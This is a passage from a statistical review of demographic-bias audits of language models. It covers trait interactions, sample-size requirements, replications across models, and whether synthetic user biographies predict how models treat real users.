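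This comparison cannot show an interaction. With two levels of each trait and equal numbers in every cell, the gap between opposite corners equals the sum of the two average effects. In Claude's refusals, for example, the corners differ by 7.6 points (10.9 − 3.32). The average effects of education (3.4) and origin (4.2) also add up to 7.6, even though the interaction is large. Gupta, Patil and colleagues also found that reading levels varied more as they added traits to the profiles, but that would happen even if the traits' effects simply added together.

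Their results for disability and caste do allow a difference of differences. Disability lowered the reading level by 1.06 grades for students from Scheduled Tribes, 0.74 for the General category, 0.68 for Other Backward Classes and 0.54 for Scheduled Castes. The General category contains the more privileged castes. Compared with it, the drop was 0.32 grades larger for Scheduled Tribes, so disability and caste compound for that group, while they partly offset each other for Other Backward Classes and Scheduled Castes. If the figures come from the main sample of 100 profiles and 50 problems, evenly divided, the 0.32-grade difference is less than two standard errors, even if every explanation is counted as independent.

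Two traits together can also have less effect than the sum of their separate effects. In some of their hateful requests, Khorramrouz and Levy combined two groups that models often refused to target when each was named alone, as in "Mexican transgender men". Refusal rates for these combinations typically fell between the rates for the two separate groups. If each label raises the refusal rate above that for a neutral target, adding the two effects would predict a higher rate for the combination than for either group alone. However, the models already refused most of these requests, which left little room for a further increase.

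### How the scale and the ceiling affect the answer

Whether two traits interact can depend on the units. Suppose a trait raises the refusal rate from 2% to 4% in one group and from 10% to 18.5% in another. The increase in percentage points is larger in the second group (8.5 versus 2), but the odds of refusal roughly double in both.

| Group | Without the trait | With the trait | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
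|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | 2.0 | 2.04 |
| B | 10% | 18.5% | 8.5 | 2.04 |

The increase is four times as large in group B when measured in percentage points, but the same in both groups when measured in odds. Both measures are valid. Percentage points show how many more users go without an answer, which matters most for judging harm. Odds are more useful for testing whether the trait shifts the model's tendency to refuse equally at different starting rates. An auditor who chooses the measure after seeing the data can often choose whether the traits appear to compound.

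Some interactions do not depend on the choice of scale. Low education slightly lowered Claude's refusal rate for Americans and nearly tripled it for foreigners. Because these changes go in opposite directions, no rescaling that preserves the order of the rates can make them equal.

Accuracy near 100% creates a similar problem. Suppose that two traits each lower the log odds of a correct answer by 1 and do not interact on that scale. On an easy test where the model normally scores 98%, either trait alone lowers the score to 94.7%, and both together lower it to 86.9%. The combined loss is 11.1 points, more than the 6.5 points expected from adding the separate losses. On a hard test where the model normally scores 50%, each trait alone lowers the score by 23 points and both together lower it by 38, which is less than the sum of the separate losses. The traits therefore seem to compound on the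 easy test and offset each other on the hard one.

The choice of scale affects the interpretation of the SciQ results because Claude normally scores 95.6%. For Iran in the country experiment, the interaction of −9.0 points is nearly five standard errors from zero, but only 2.3 in log odds. The interaction in the education experiment is large on both scales.

Coarse rating scales can also create interactions. When Rahul and colleagues rounded their artificial answers to four or five categories, about three of the 738 pairs in an average dataset departed noticeably from the sum of their separate effects, even though they had built no interactions into the data.

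### How much data an interaction needs

Suppose that an auditor divides N independent responses equally among four cells, and that individual responses have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect of one trait, called its main effect, compares two halves of the data, so its standard error is

√[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N.

An interaction combines four averages, each from a quarter of the data:

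√[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of an estimated interaction is twice that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction takes four times as much data as detecting a main effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, it takes sixteen times as much. Andrew Gelman derives these figures in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) and shows how they depend on the pattern of effects.

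| Effect of the trait in each group | Main effect | Interaction | Data needed, compared with the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 0 | 20 | 40 | Same amount |
| 30 and 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 25 and 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |

Claude's refusals resemble the first row, which is why the interaction is so clear. Gelman considers the third row a reasonable default when a trait has a fairly stable effect. In that case, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. When the interaction is significant, its estimate is on average more than three times too large.

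For refusals, the number of independent responses per cell needed for 80% power at the 0.05 level is approximately

n = 4 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/δ²,

where p is the typical refusal rate and δ is the interaction the auditor wants to detect. The 2.8 is the number of standard errors that gives 80% power. With a refusal rate of 4%, detecting an interaction of 2 points takes about 3,000 responses per cell, or 12,000 in total. A main effect of 2 points takes about 750 per cell. Detecting an interaction of 1 point takes 12,000 per cell. Using the same questions in all four cells reduces these numbers.

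The auditor also needs enough biographies. One design uses four matched versions of each base text, one per cell. If the interaction varies between base texts with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting an average interaction of 2 points takes at least eight base texts, even with unlimited questions. If the biographies are unrelated and their refusal rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, it takes about 70 biographies per cell.

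### A procedure for testing two traits

1. Before collecting data, choose the scale and the smallest interaction that would matter. Use these to calculate the numbers of questions and base texts.

2. Write each base text in all four combinations of the two traits and change nothing else. If a third feature such as halting English tends to accompany one of the traits, vary it independently, which makes eight versions.

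3. Put the same questions to the model after every version. For each base text and question, average over the runs and calculate the difference of differences.

4. Average these values and obtain a confidence interval by resampling whole base texts and whole questions. For an interaction in odds, calculate the ratio of odds ratios in each resample, or fit a logistic regression that contains the product of the two traits.

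5. Publish all four rates alongside the interaction and its interval. Readers can then see whether the combined group fares worse or another group fares unusually well, and can recalculate the result on a different scale.

In a regression with an interaction term, how the two traits are coded affects what their separate coefficients mean. If American is coded as 0 and foreign as 1, the coefficient for education is its effect among Americans only. Coding both traits as −½ and +½ makes it the average effect across the two origins. Reports sometimes present the effect among Americans as though it were this average.

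A crossed design can produce implausible personas. To separate the effects of different traits, Rahul and colleagues assigned most of them independently, so their data include men described as lesbian. A model may react to the contradiction in such a profile instead of to either identity. Auditors should have readers flag implausible combinations and should repeat the analysis without them.

### Multilevel models for many intersecting groups

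Six traits with four levels each define 4,096 groups, too many to test with separate sets of biographies. Epidemiologists face the same problem in studies of health inequality and often use a multilevel model known as MAIHDA. For response i from group j, it has the form

y_ij = (sum of the separate trait effects) + u_j + e_ij.

The term u_j is the group's departure from the additive prediction, and e_ij is the remaining variation between responses. The u_j terms have variance τ², and partial pooling moves them toward zero, most of all for small groups. An estimate of τ² near zero suggests that adding the separate effects describes most groups well. For refusals, the same terms go into a logistic model.

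The model is better at describing the overall pattern than at identifying individual groups. Rahul and colleagues ran it as published on 30 artificial datasets with rounded answers and no planted interactions, and it flagged at least one pair of traits in 97% of them. When they planted interactions, it found 76% of them, but only 28% of the pairs it flagged were correct. Part of this failure is unsurprising, because the published procedure does not correct for the number of groups and rounding itself creates some interactions. Their own method flagged at least one pair in 20% of 150 similar datasets without planted interactions, still four times the intended rate.

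An auditor can use a multilevel model to find pairs of traits that may compound, then test those pairs with matched sets of four profiles. Rahul and colleagues ran such a test after their screening, changing two labels in a profile and keeping the rest. As a benchmark, they changed adult to senior citizen and middle class to upper middle class, two small changes that they did not expect to interact. The interaction between being transgender and being queer was about five times as large as this benchmark and appeared in all 13 open models. Changing a rich Brahmin to a poor working-class Dalit produced an interaction above the benchmark in 12 models, although the screening had seldom flagged caste because its groups were too small.

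Even these interactions were small on the original scales. A typical model gave queer transgender people anxiety scores 0.28 points lower, on a 0-to-21 scale, than the two labels' separate effects would predict. Rewording the prompts weakened or removed that effect in most models. About half of all flagged pairs reappeared in a new sample of people.

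## What repeat studies on other models have found

Repeating an audit is the most direct way to check its findings, which soon need rechecking because developers replace their models so often. There are three kinds of repeat study, and a failure to find the original effect means something different in each.

| Kind of repeat | What stays the same | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | Model version, prompts, settings and scoring | The first result came from chance, a mistake or a setting that nobody recorded |
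| Same design on another model | Prompts and scoring | The effect does not hold for that model, though it may have been real in the first one |
| New test of the same idea | Only the hypothesis | The effect depends on the original texts, questions or format, or the new test is too weak to detect it |

Exact reruns are hard because companies retire old versions of their commercial models. Of the three models in the Poole-Dayan study, only Llama 3 8B has weights that anyone can download. The same model can also behave differently depending on how it is run. In their audit of pain treatment, Young and Matthews ran Gemma 3 12B both as a compressed copy on their own workstation and as a more precise copy through a commercial service. The more precise copy recommended the high opioid dose 23 to 25 percentage points more often, although its pain ratings were nearly the same. The serving software,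 the provider and the prompt template also differed, so the cause is unclear. An auditor who wants others to be able to rerun an experiment therefore has to record all of these details, as well as the model's precision.

### Reruns of the biography tests

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have rerun the biographies of Poole-Dayan and colleagues on current models. When MIT News covered the study in February 2026, the results still came from the three original models. (Researchers have reproduced the study by Kearney and colleagues, which used real conversations.)

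The biography tests by Perez and colleagues have received more attention. In one of their sycophancy tests, a fictional user describes herself, states an opinion about research on language processing, and asks whether the model agrees with a claim on that subject. Perez and colleagues reported that larger models sided with the user much more often, even without any training on human ratings. A 2023 forum post, *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, repeated the test on OpenAI's base models, which have only learned to predict text. A model that ignored the user's opinion would agree with her about 50% of the time. The model davinci agreed 53.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.2% to 56.4%) and davinci-002 53.5% (51.3% to 55.8%). A commenter reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4.

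In the discussion below the post, readers checked possible reasons for the disagreement. One of the original researchers asked whether the post had used a different measure of agreement. It had, but switching to the original measure barely changed the results. Another reader noticed that the original prompts ended with the words "I believe the best answer is". Adding those words moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%. A third reader suspected that the original base models had received a kind of extra training that Perez had already ruled out. The most likely remaining explanation is that the two companies' base models differ. The post tested agreement with opinions, so it does not cover the education test, which checks whether a model gives less educated users wrong answers.

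Vaugrante and colleagues tested the education effect in June 2024, using new questions and models. They hand-picked 150 error-free tasks from each of five reasoning benchmarks and put a biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before each task. Averaged over six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, accuracy was about 1 point below the control with either kind of biography (p = 0.20 and 0.27). Accuracy was 0.1 points higher for the uneducated users than for the educated ones.

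This is good evidence against a general education effect on reasoning tasks, but it does not rule out an effect in one model. If accuracy fell by 6 points in Claude 3 Opus and stayed the same in the other five models, the average would fall by only 1 point. Two differences from the Poole-Dayan study could also matter. This study let the models reason before answering, whereas Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked for only the answer choice. It varied only education, whereas in the Poole-Dayan study Claude's accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and foreign.

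Other new tests have found differences in how models answer different users. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) placed first-person descriptions before about 4,100 factual questions and tested six models from the Claude, Llama and DeepSeek families. Each question had a different description, so the results do not depend on one or two texts. The models were less accurate for users described as having a basic reading level, but the paper's example of such a user is "a young student", so reading level and age vary together. Each model also wrote most of the descriptions used to test it, so different models received different texts.

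*Lost in Translation* (2026) tested the effect of English proficiency by varying the writing itself, using 190,911 prompt variants and 34 open-weight models. It found that the least fluent prompts received lower-quality answers. At its lowest grammar level, "communication often breaks down", so some of the loss in quality may come from unclear questions rather than from how the models treat the people who write them.

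### Tests that found little or nothing

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, by Sorokovikova and colleagues, found almost no differences on MMLU exam questions but many in salary advice. This suggests that bias appears more in advice than in factual answers, although the two experiments also differed in whom they described. In the exam experiment, the prompt assigned the model an identity, such as "You are a female." This tests role-playing, so the result isn't evidence of how models treat users. In the salary experiment, the user wrote "I am a female" and asked what salary to request for a junior or senior job in one of five fields in Denver.

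Between 21% and 34% of the salary comparisons were significant, depending on the model. Each compared 30 responses to one prompt with 30 responses to another, so the tests show that the wording of these prompts changed the advice, but not how much other descriptions of the same people would change it. Some of the words are also relevant to a person's job prospects. Refugees mostly received lower figures than expatriates, and a model might reasonably infer that an expatriate already has an employer willing to pay for relocation. The lower figures for women are harder to defend on those grounds.

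Young and Matthews's pain-management audit, from November 2026, is the most thorough study to report a null result. They varied a patient's race and sex, either by stating them or through a name, and asked models to rate the patient's pain and decide on treatment. They first tested four open-weight models on six cases they had drafted with a language model's help. They then tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, on the same six cases. They also tested most of these configurations on 50 cases written by a clinician.

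None of the larger study's 1,386 comparisons was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. When the researchers instead applied a Holm correction separately to each set of seven comparisons with a White man, six were significant. All six favored Black patients, by 0.15 to 0.17 points on the ten-point pain scale or by about 10 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid. The strongest of the six had an uncorrected p-value of about 0.0007, low enough to pass easily in a set of seven comparisons but not in a set of 1,386.

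The pain ratings support a claim of equivalence, not just a failure to find a difference. Every difference was equivalent to zero within one point, and 237 of the 238 differences on the clinician's cases were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The estimates for opioid decisions were less precise. On the six drafted cases with the first four models, the confidence intervals reached −25 and +20 percentage points, so the data could not rule out differences of about 20 points. On the clinician's 50 cases, 229 of 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid were equivalent to zero within 10 points.

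Six cases were too few for the test to find a significant effect, however large. The researchers calculated p-values by flipping the sign of each case's difference in every possible way. Six cases allow only 64 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. With seven comparisons, the Holm correction requires at least one p-value below 0.007 for any result to be significant.

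When names conveyed identity, Gemma 3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men, but this apparent pattern came from one of the two names used for White men. The other groups' pain ratings were on average 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An audit with Greg Baker as its only White man would have concluded that the model rates White men's pain lower than everyone else's. The researchers did not formally test the gap between the two names, so it could also be chance.

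The audit prompted models to act as physicians assessing a third party, so its results provide little evidence about whether a chatbot would give Black users worse advice about their own pain.

### Tests that found large differences

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, four questions about quitting smoking. They used twelve personas, which combined four ages (16, 21, 40 and 68) with three levels of expertise, and each model answered each question five times per persona. Every model named prescription medications least often to the teenage personas. Across the models, the gap between teenagers and the age group that received these names most often ranged from 32 to 67 percentage points.

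The study has only one text for each combination of age and expertise, so three texts stand for all teenagers. The published significance tests cover the effect of a corrective system prompt, not the gaps between personas. GPT-5.5 named the medications in 22% of replies to teenagers and about 86% of replies to adults, a gap too large for variation between texts to explain easily. For three teenage and nine adult texts to produce a gap like this by chance, the rates for individual texts would need a standard deviation of nearly 50 points, which is about the maximum possible for a percentage. Claude Haiku 4.5's gap from the average adult is 22 points, which a standard deviation of 16 points could explain.

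A real difference is also not necessarily unfair, because regulators have not approved these medications for minors. The scoring searched for drug names, so it could not distinguish a recommendation from an explanation of why a drug is unsuitable for a 16-year-old.

The results for expertise were mixed. In five of the six models, self-described experts received fewer basic facts than novices. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet, which gave novices 4.17 of seven facts and experts 2.74. But all six models were more likely to refer novices than experts to a doctor or another authority. Claude Haiku did so in 61% of replies to novices and 9% of replies to experts. Other details in the biographies may have contributed to these differences. One expert was a lung specialist who had been "a closet smoker for years". Claude Sonnet's reply to him contained only two of the seven facts and dwelt on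 the shame that healthcare providers who smoke often feel. His secrecy may have prompted that response more than his expertise did.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, used many more biographies. They took 30 base profiles and wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each, differing in family background, connections and wealth. They placed these in the system prompt as the assistant's memory of the user and gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, with questions such as how a man will feel about an unexpected promotion. Seven models scored significantly differently for the two versions, and six of them did better with the advantaged users. The gap was 5.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 (81.6% against 76.6%) and 2.7 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Qwen2.5 7B did 6.9 points better with the disadvantaged users.

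The weak point here is the number of questions. Removing nine items whose answers might depend on a person's background left 33. If the effect of disadvantage varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, 33 questions give a standard error of 2.6 points in the average effect. Claude's gap could then easily come from the choice of questions, while the gaps for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 would be harder to explain that way.

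The comparisons with the no-profile baseline look even less reliable. The paper marks Phi-4-mini's drop from 54.55% to 54.08% as significant, but the baseline score is 18 correct answers out of 33, which has a standard error of almost 9 points. The test apparently treated that score as exact. Claude 3.5 Haiku's baseline score of 69.05% is impossible with 33 questions but matches 29 correct out of 42, so it may include the items the researchers meant to remove.

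Fang and colleagues report no correction for multiple tests. This is a smaller problem than the number of questions, because if the tests were valid, chance alone would produce far fewer than 7 significant results in 15. As in the cue comparisons, adding any profile often affected results more than the profile's content did. Llama 3.2 90B scored 20 points lower with an advantaged profile than with none, and another 2.7 points lower with a disadvantaged one.

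### Why the results disagree

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models with the same design, using more than 24,000 pairs of applications for each. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favored White applicants by 2.12 percentage points. An OpenAI model from 2024 favored Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no significant gap. Audits of different models can therefore reach different conclusions that are each correct for the model tested.

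*User awareness in frontier models*, a 2026 forum study, compared 24 models and found that a user identified as Amanda received lower grades and less confident answers in all six model families. Newer versions showed no consistent trend in how equally they treated users. They mentioned the user less often in their written reasoning, so auditors who look for bias there may miss it.

**The benchmark became too easy.** GPT-4 already scored 96% on SciQ without a biography. If a biography halves the odds of a correct answer, a model that normally scores 80% falls to 67%, but one that normally scores 98% falls only to 96%. A rerun of the Poole-Dayan study on current models could therefore find much smaller accuracy gaps even if the models respond to education as strongly as before. Refusals are a better outcome to compare, because a model can refuse even an easy question.

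The tasks in these studies measure different things. Young and Matthews first tried cases that stated the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models copied that number every time, so their ratings could not have revealed a bias. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, a forum post, describes an effect that ordinary exam questions would miss. Its author manipulated Llama 2 13B's internal representation of the user's education, then had the user correct an arithmetic mistake. The model accepted the correction 99.5% of the time when the user was represented as educated and 64% when represented as uneducated. As the title indicates, it also gave in more readily to educated users who were wrong. These results come from one old model on one task, though the author writes that repeating the test on a newer model would need only modest funding.

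The smoking-cessation audit used first-person biographies as persona cues, the emotional-reasoning study used a stored profile, and the pain audit used labels and names. Different cues for the same group often lead to different conclusions, so these studies would probably disagree somewhat even if they had used the same models and questions.

A null result may only mean that the study was too small. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests how models act on applications and patients, found that 4 of its 34 results remained significant after correction. It specifies in advance that a repeat in which about a third of the results exceeded the noise level would show that its mostly null findings came from a small sample. Vohra and Ravikiran publish the smallest difference that each part of their audit could reliably detect. For rankings, it was 0.13 positions for loans and 0.23 for medical triage,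 so their null result is more informative for loans. Few other audits provide either kind of information.

**Researchers and journals prefer positive results.** Suppose a biography lowers accuracy by 2 points, and many auditors each measure this effect with a standard error of 2 points. Only about 17% of them will get a significant result, and those results will average about 5 points. If only those results are published, the published effect will be about two and a half times the true one. About five out of six reruns of the same size will not find a significant effect, even though the effect exists.

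Selection can also happen within a single paper. Vaugrante and colleagues describe a study that claimed a relative improvement of 115% from adding emotional phrases to prompts, such as "This is very important to my career". That study focused on the best of its 11 phrases. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged over all 11, they found an improvement of 4.42% on the same group of tasks. An audit that highlights its most striking persona makes the same mistake.

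### Comparing studies by their intervals

Counts of significant results are a poor way to compare two studies. Gupta, Patil and colleagues found 209 significant differences among 928 comparisons after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, while Young and Matthews found none among 1,386. But the first study measured the reading level of explanations for students, and the second measured clinical decisions about patients. The studies also differed in what they counted as one observation. Young and Matthews averaged the responses to each case before testing, which makes significant results rarer than treating every response as independent.

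A better method is to choose a comparison that both studies made, estimate its size in each, and calculate an interval for the difference between the two estimates:

(d₁ − d₂) ± 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two estimated effects, and SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors. The table applies this to the effect of low education, meaning accuracy for less educated users minus accuracy for highly educated users. The figures for Claude 3 Opus come from the Poole-Dayan education experiment on SciQ, assuming a single run. The standard error for the study by Vaugrante and colleagues, about 0.9 points, is calculated from its chi-square results.

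| Result | Effect of low education, in points | 95% interval | Difference from Vaugrante and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaugrante and colleagues, six models | +0.1 | −1.6 to +1.8 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus, American users | −2.4 | −4.6 to −0.2 | 2.5 (−0.4 to 5.4) |
| Claude 3 Opus, Iranian users | −25.5 | −28.7 to −22.3 | 25.6 (22.0 to 29.2) |

For American users, the two studies' results are compatible because the interval for the difference between them includes zero. The fact that only one is significant does not show that the replication failed. For Iranian users, the results clearly differ, but the comparison can't show why because the studies used different biographies, questions and sets of models.

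Two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so checking the two original intervals for overlap is not enough. If the standard errors are equal, the intervals overlap whenever the estimates are less than 3.9 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at 2.8.

These intervals apply only to the biographies the researchers used. If each study had one biography per group and individual biographies varied by 5 points, the intervals in the last column would have to extend about 20 points in each direction to cover less educated users in general. The interval for Iranian users would still exclude zero, by about 6 points. For American users, it would run from about −17 to +22 points, which is too wide to tell whether the two studies agree.

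## Whether synthetic biographies predict the treatment of real users

A synthetic biography predicts how a model treats real users only if users with the trait reveal it, the model picks it up, and the model then responds as it does to the biography. An auditor could therefore know little about the treatment of real users even after testing hundreds of biographies, handling every statistical problem correctly and replicating the result on several models.

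A simple calculation shows how much of an effect can disappear on the way. Let Δ be the gap between two groups of biographies, q the share of real users with the trait whom the model recognizes as having it, and f the share of other users whom it wrongly places in the same group. If recognition is the only way the trait matters, the gap between the real groups is

(q − f) × Δ.

In the education experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus scored 25.5 points lower on SciQ when the biography described a less educated Iranian than when it described a highly educated one. If Claude recognized one in ten real users who were less educated Iranians and misclassified no one, the average gap would be about 2.6 points, but Claude would still score 25.5 points lower for the users it recognized. Real groups also differ in ways that a biography leaves out, such as the subjects they ask about,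 so the real gap could be larger than the synthetic one or reversed.

### What users reveal

People tell chatbots a lot about themselves, but they rarely introduce themselves with details such as age or gender. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) analyzed complete ChatGPT histories donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model labeled 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. A quarter of those messages concerned work or education, while only 1.5% gave an age and 0.3% a gender.

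Education is therefore a more realistic trait to audit than gender if the cue is an explicit statement. But the education category includes both a student who mentions a thesis and a user who mentions leaving school at 14, and people may be more willing to mention a degree than the lack of one.

Memory features turn passing remarks into a lasting description of the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from real ChatGPT accounts and found that ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without an explicit request from the user. Among participants with any stored memories, 91% had entries containing personal data. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined the memories of 766 users and found that socio-demographic details made up 62% of the health-related information in them. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) reported that ChatGPT had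 access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats.

### What models infer

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a model can infer about a user from a single conversation. The study gave Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, 7,481 conversations from PRISM, a dataset of paid participants' conversations with various chatbots that includes their self-reported demographics. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users explicitly identified themselves, then asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer traits from each user's whole history.

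The table compares each model with the simplest alternative, always guessing the most common group. The figures for whole histories are calculated from the published results for each group.

| Trait | One conversation: model correct | One conversation: constant guess correct | Whole history: model correct | Whole history: constant guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70% | 59% | – | – |
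| Gender | 59% | 50% | 76% | 66% |
| Age | 51% | 53% | 52% | 40% |
| Education | 33% | 60% | – | – |
| Country | – | – | 81% | 43% |

The education result is the most relevant to the biography studies. Kimi placed users in one of three education levels no more accurately than a random draw. English proficiency was the easiest trait to infer, which is plausible because it shows in every sentence. Whole histories revealed much more about age and country than single conversations did, but for gender the advantage over a constant guess was about the same. The two studies used different models and populations, so only large differences between their results mean much.

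Models can also place users in the wrong group. Llama classified 165 of the 360 women as men, and it often classified Nigerian and Pakistani users as American or British. Its explanations associated technical subjects with men and fluent English with the United States. If an assistant acts on such guesses, a biography of a Pakistani engineer doesn't predict how it will treat a real Pakistani engineer whom it classifies as American. For gender, Llama correctly classified half of the women and misclassified about 8% of the men as women, so a gap in treatment between female and male biographies would shrink to roughly 42% of its size between real women and men.

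Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Gemma and Llama models to look for user traits that the models encoded but did not state in their output. In some later layers, these classifiers usually did better than constant or random guessing, but they were still inaccurate. A single conversation apparently gives a model only weak evidence of the user's background, whereas a biography states it outright.

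### Real users asking the same questions

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) provide the most direct evidence on the third condition in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, split evenly among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant pasted 13 prompts into their own account, starting a new chat for each, and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies. Two were medical exam questions from MMLU, and two asked whether an action was ethically acceptable.

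The researchers sent the same prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no information about a user. They also tried three kinds of simulated user:

- a random earlier conversation from a public collection, placed before the question
- the earlier conversations in that collection most similar to the question
- a short profile, such as a mayor who wants better public health services, followed by five sentences about, for instance, grandchildren and glasses

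On all nine questions, the models gave more varied recommendations to real users than in reply to queries without user information. When asked for companies the user might like, they named Tesla in 93% of replies without user information but in 35% of replies to real users. Of the three simulations, profiles came closest to this variety and sometimes exceeded it. On one of the exam questions, the models gave all four answer options across real users. Only the profiles produced a similar spread, and they led to the correct answer more often.

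Personalization is probably not the only reason for the extra variety. A consumer chatbot has its own system prompt and settings, and it may have access to the user's approximate location, which matters for questions about restaurants. Asking participants to repeat some questions with memory switched off would have separated these influences. Participants probably also made some copying errors. Of the 50 chat links the researchers checked, 32 were usable, and 27 of those showed a correctly copied answer to the right question in a fresh chat. Half of the 1,606 people who began the survey did not finish it, some because they were reluctant to log in.

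### Why matching variety does not validate a group difference

Wang and colleagues call profiles a promising way to simulate real users, provided researchers can match the distribution of responses. An audit needs a stricter match than theirs because it measures the difference between groups, and they measured only overall variety.

For two groups of equal size, the overall variance of the answers is

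W² + (G/2)²,

where W is the standard deviation within each group and G is the gap between the group averages. Very different combinations of W and G can give the same total. Suppose that real users from two groups receive the same salary advice on average, while the corresponding biographies produce a gap of $4,000.

| | Average for group A | Average for group B | Standard deviation within groups | Overall standard deviation |
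|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | $90,000 | $90,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Biographies | $92,000 | $88,000 | $4,583 | $5,000 |

The biographies reproduce the overall spread exactly but show a gap between the two groups that doesn't exist among real users. Swapping the two groups' averages would leave the spread unchanged, so a matching spread can't confirm even the direction of a difference.

Wang and colleagues balanced their sample by race and gender but did not report answers by group, and they did not write the profiles to represent those groups. Their anonymized data are public, so others could compare real users' results by group. However, with 200 Black and 200 White users per chatbot, a comparison on a single question answered correctly half the time would have an 80% chance of detecting only a gap of at least about 14 points.

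### Advice after real conversations

Kearney and colleagues did report differences between real groups. They placed all 8,011 PRISM conversations, from 1,396 people, before questions about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries, and recorded the answers of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Non-White users received lower salary recommendations than White users, and older users received lower ones than younger users, but these differences were small, the largest averaging just over $400.

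Two choices affect how far these results extend. For medicine and law, the researchers kept the questions on which the models were least certain, where any influence is easiest to detect. When estimating average differences across all questions, they also left out the term for the individual user because its estimated variance was close to zero. If a conversation does shift many answers in the same direction, the confidence intervals are too narrow.

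Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated much of this experiment on three other open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B). They used PRISM and a second collection of 26,521 conversations with participants in India and the United States. They averaged each participant's answers before testing, which accounts for the repeated answers, and applied a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

Many group differences were significant, but all were small. Where salary advice differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. In the other four domains, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 questions out of 50. These figures probably overstate the typical difference, because they compare the most extreme groups and exclude nonsignificant results.

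Answers differed least by education level and political leaning, whereas in the biography experiments low education accounted for many of the largest effects. This result does not refute those experiments, because the study measured advice instead of accuracy and used different models, and paid participants in online studies may include few people with very little schooling. But it does not support the idea that education matters as much in ordinary conversations as it does in biographies.

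Both studies found that women and non-binary users receive more politically liberal answers, but only Neplenbroek and colleagues found that younger users receive slightly lower salary recommendations. Effects this small may depend on the model even when the conversations are real.

For any one user, the preceding conversation affected the salary recommendation much more than the user's group did. With Gemma, the average difference between two people from the same group who discussed the same topic was $1,494, about four times the typical significant group gap. A single conversation could move a recommendation by up to $20,000, but that is the most extreme difference among thousands of conversations and should not be compared with an average group gap. A group gap can still be the greater injustice, because it keeps disadvantaging the same people, while the effects of individual conversations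 tend to cancel out over time.

### Whether topic explains the gap away

Neplenbroek and colleagues next asked which features of a conversation predict the advice that follows it. Their regression included the user's demographics and the conversation's emotion, politeness, readability, length and topic. Topic was generally the best predictor. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, while those about job search or tight budgets led to lower ones. In one case, from the second collection, the regression accounted for 77.5% of the variation in Llama's salary advice. Most conversations in that collection began with one of 560 set prompts, so two people with the same topic had usually started with the same words.

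The researchers compared pairs of users in PRISM, where people chose their own words. The table shows the average difference in Gemma's salary recommendations within each kind of pair.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different demographic groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two users from the same group differ by $184 more on average if their topics differ, and a different group adds $14 when the topic is the same. The 13-fold ratio between these figures understates group differences. When individual answers vary widely, a steady gap between two groups barely changes the average distance between their members, because it widens the difference for some pairs and narrows it for others. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, the $14 corresponds to a gap of about $250 between groups and the $184 to a gap of about $950 between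 topics, which is about four times as large. Topic would then account for only about a fifth of the variation, and most of the difference between users would come from neither topic nor group.

Differences in conversation topic can create a gap between groups even if the model never infers anyone's identity. Suppose that 30% of younger users and 10% of older users have discussed a job search, and that doing so lowers the salary the model recommends by $1,000. The average recommendation will then be $200 lower for younger users. Neplenbroek and colleagues found several patterns of this kind in PRISM. For example, women and non-binary users talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and those conversations led to more liberal answers.

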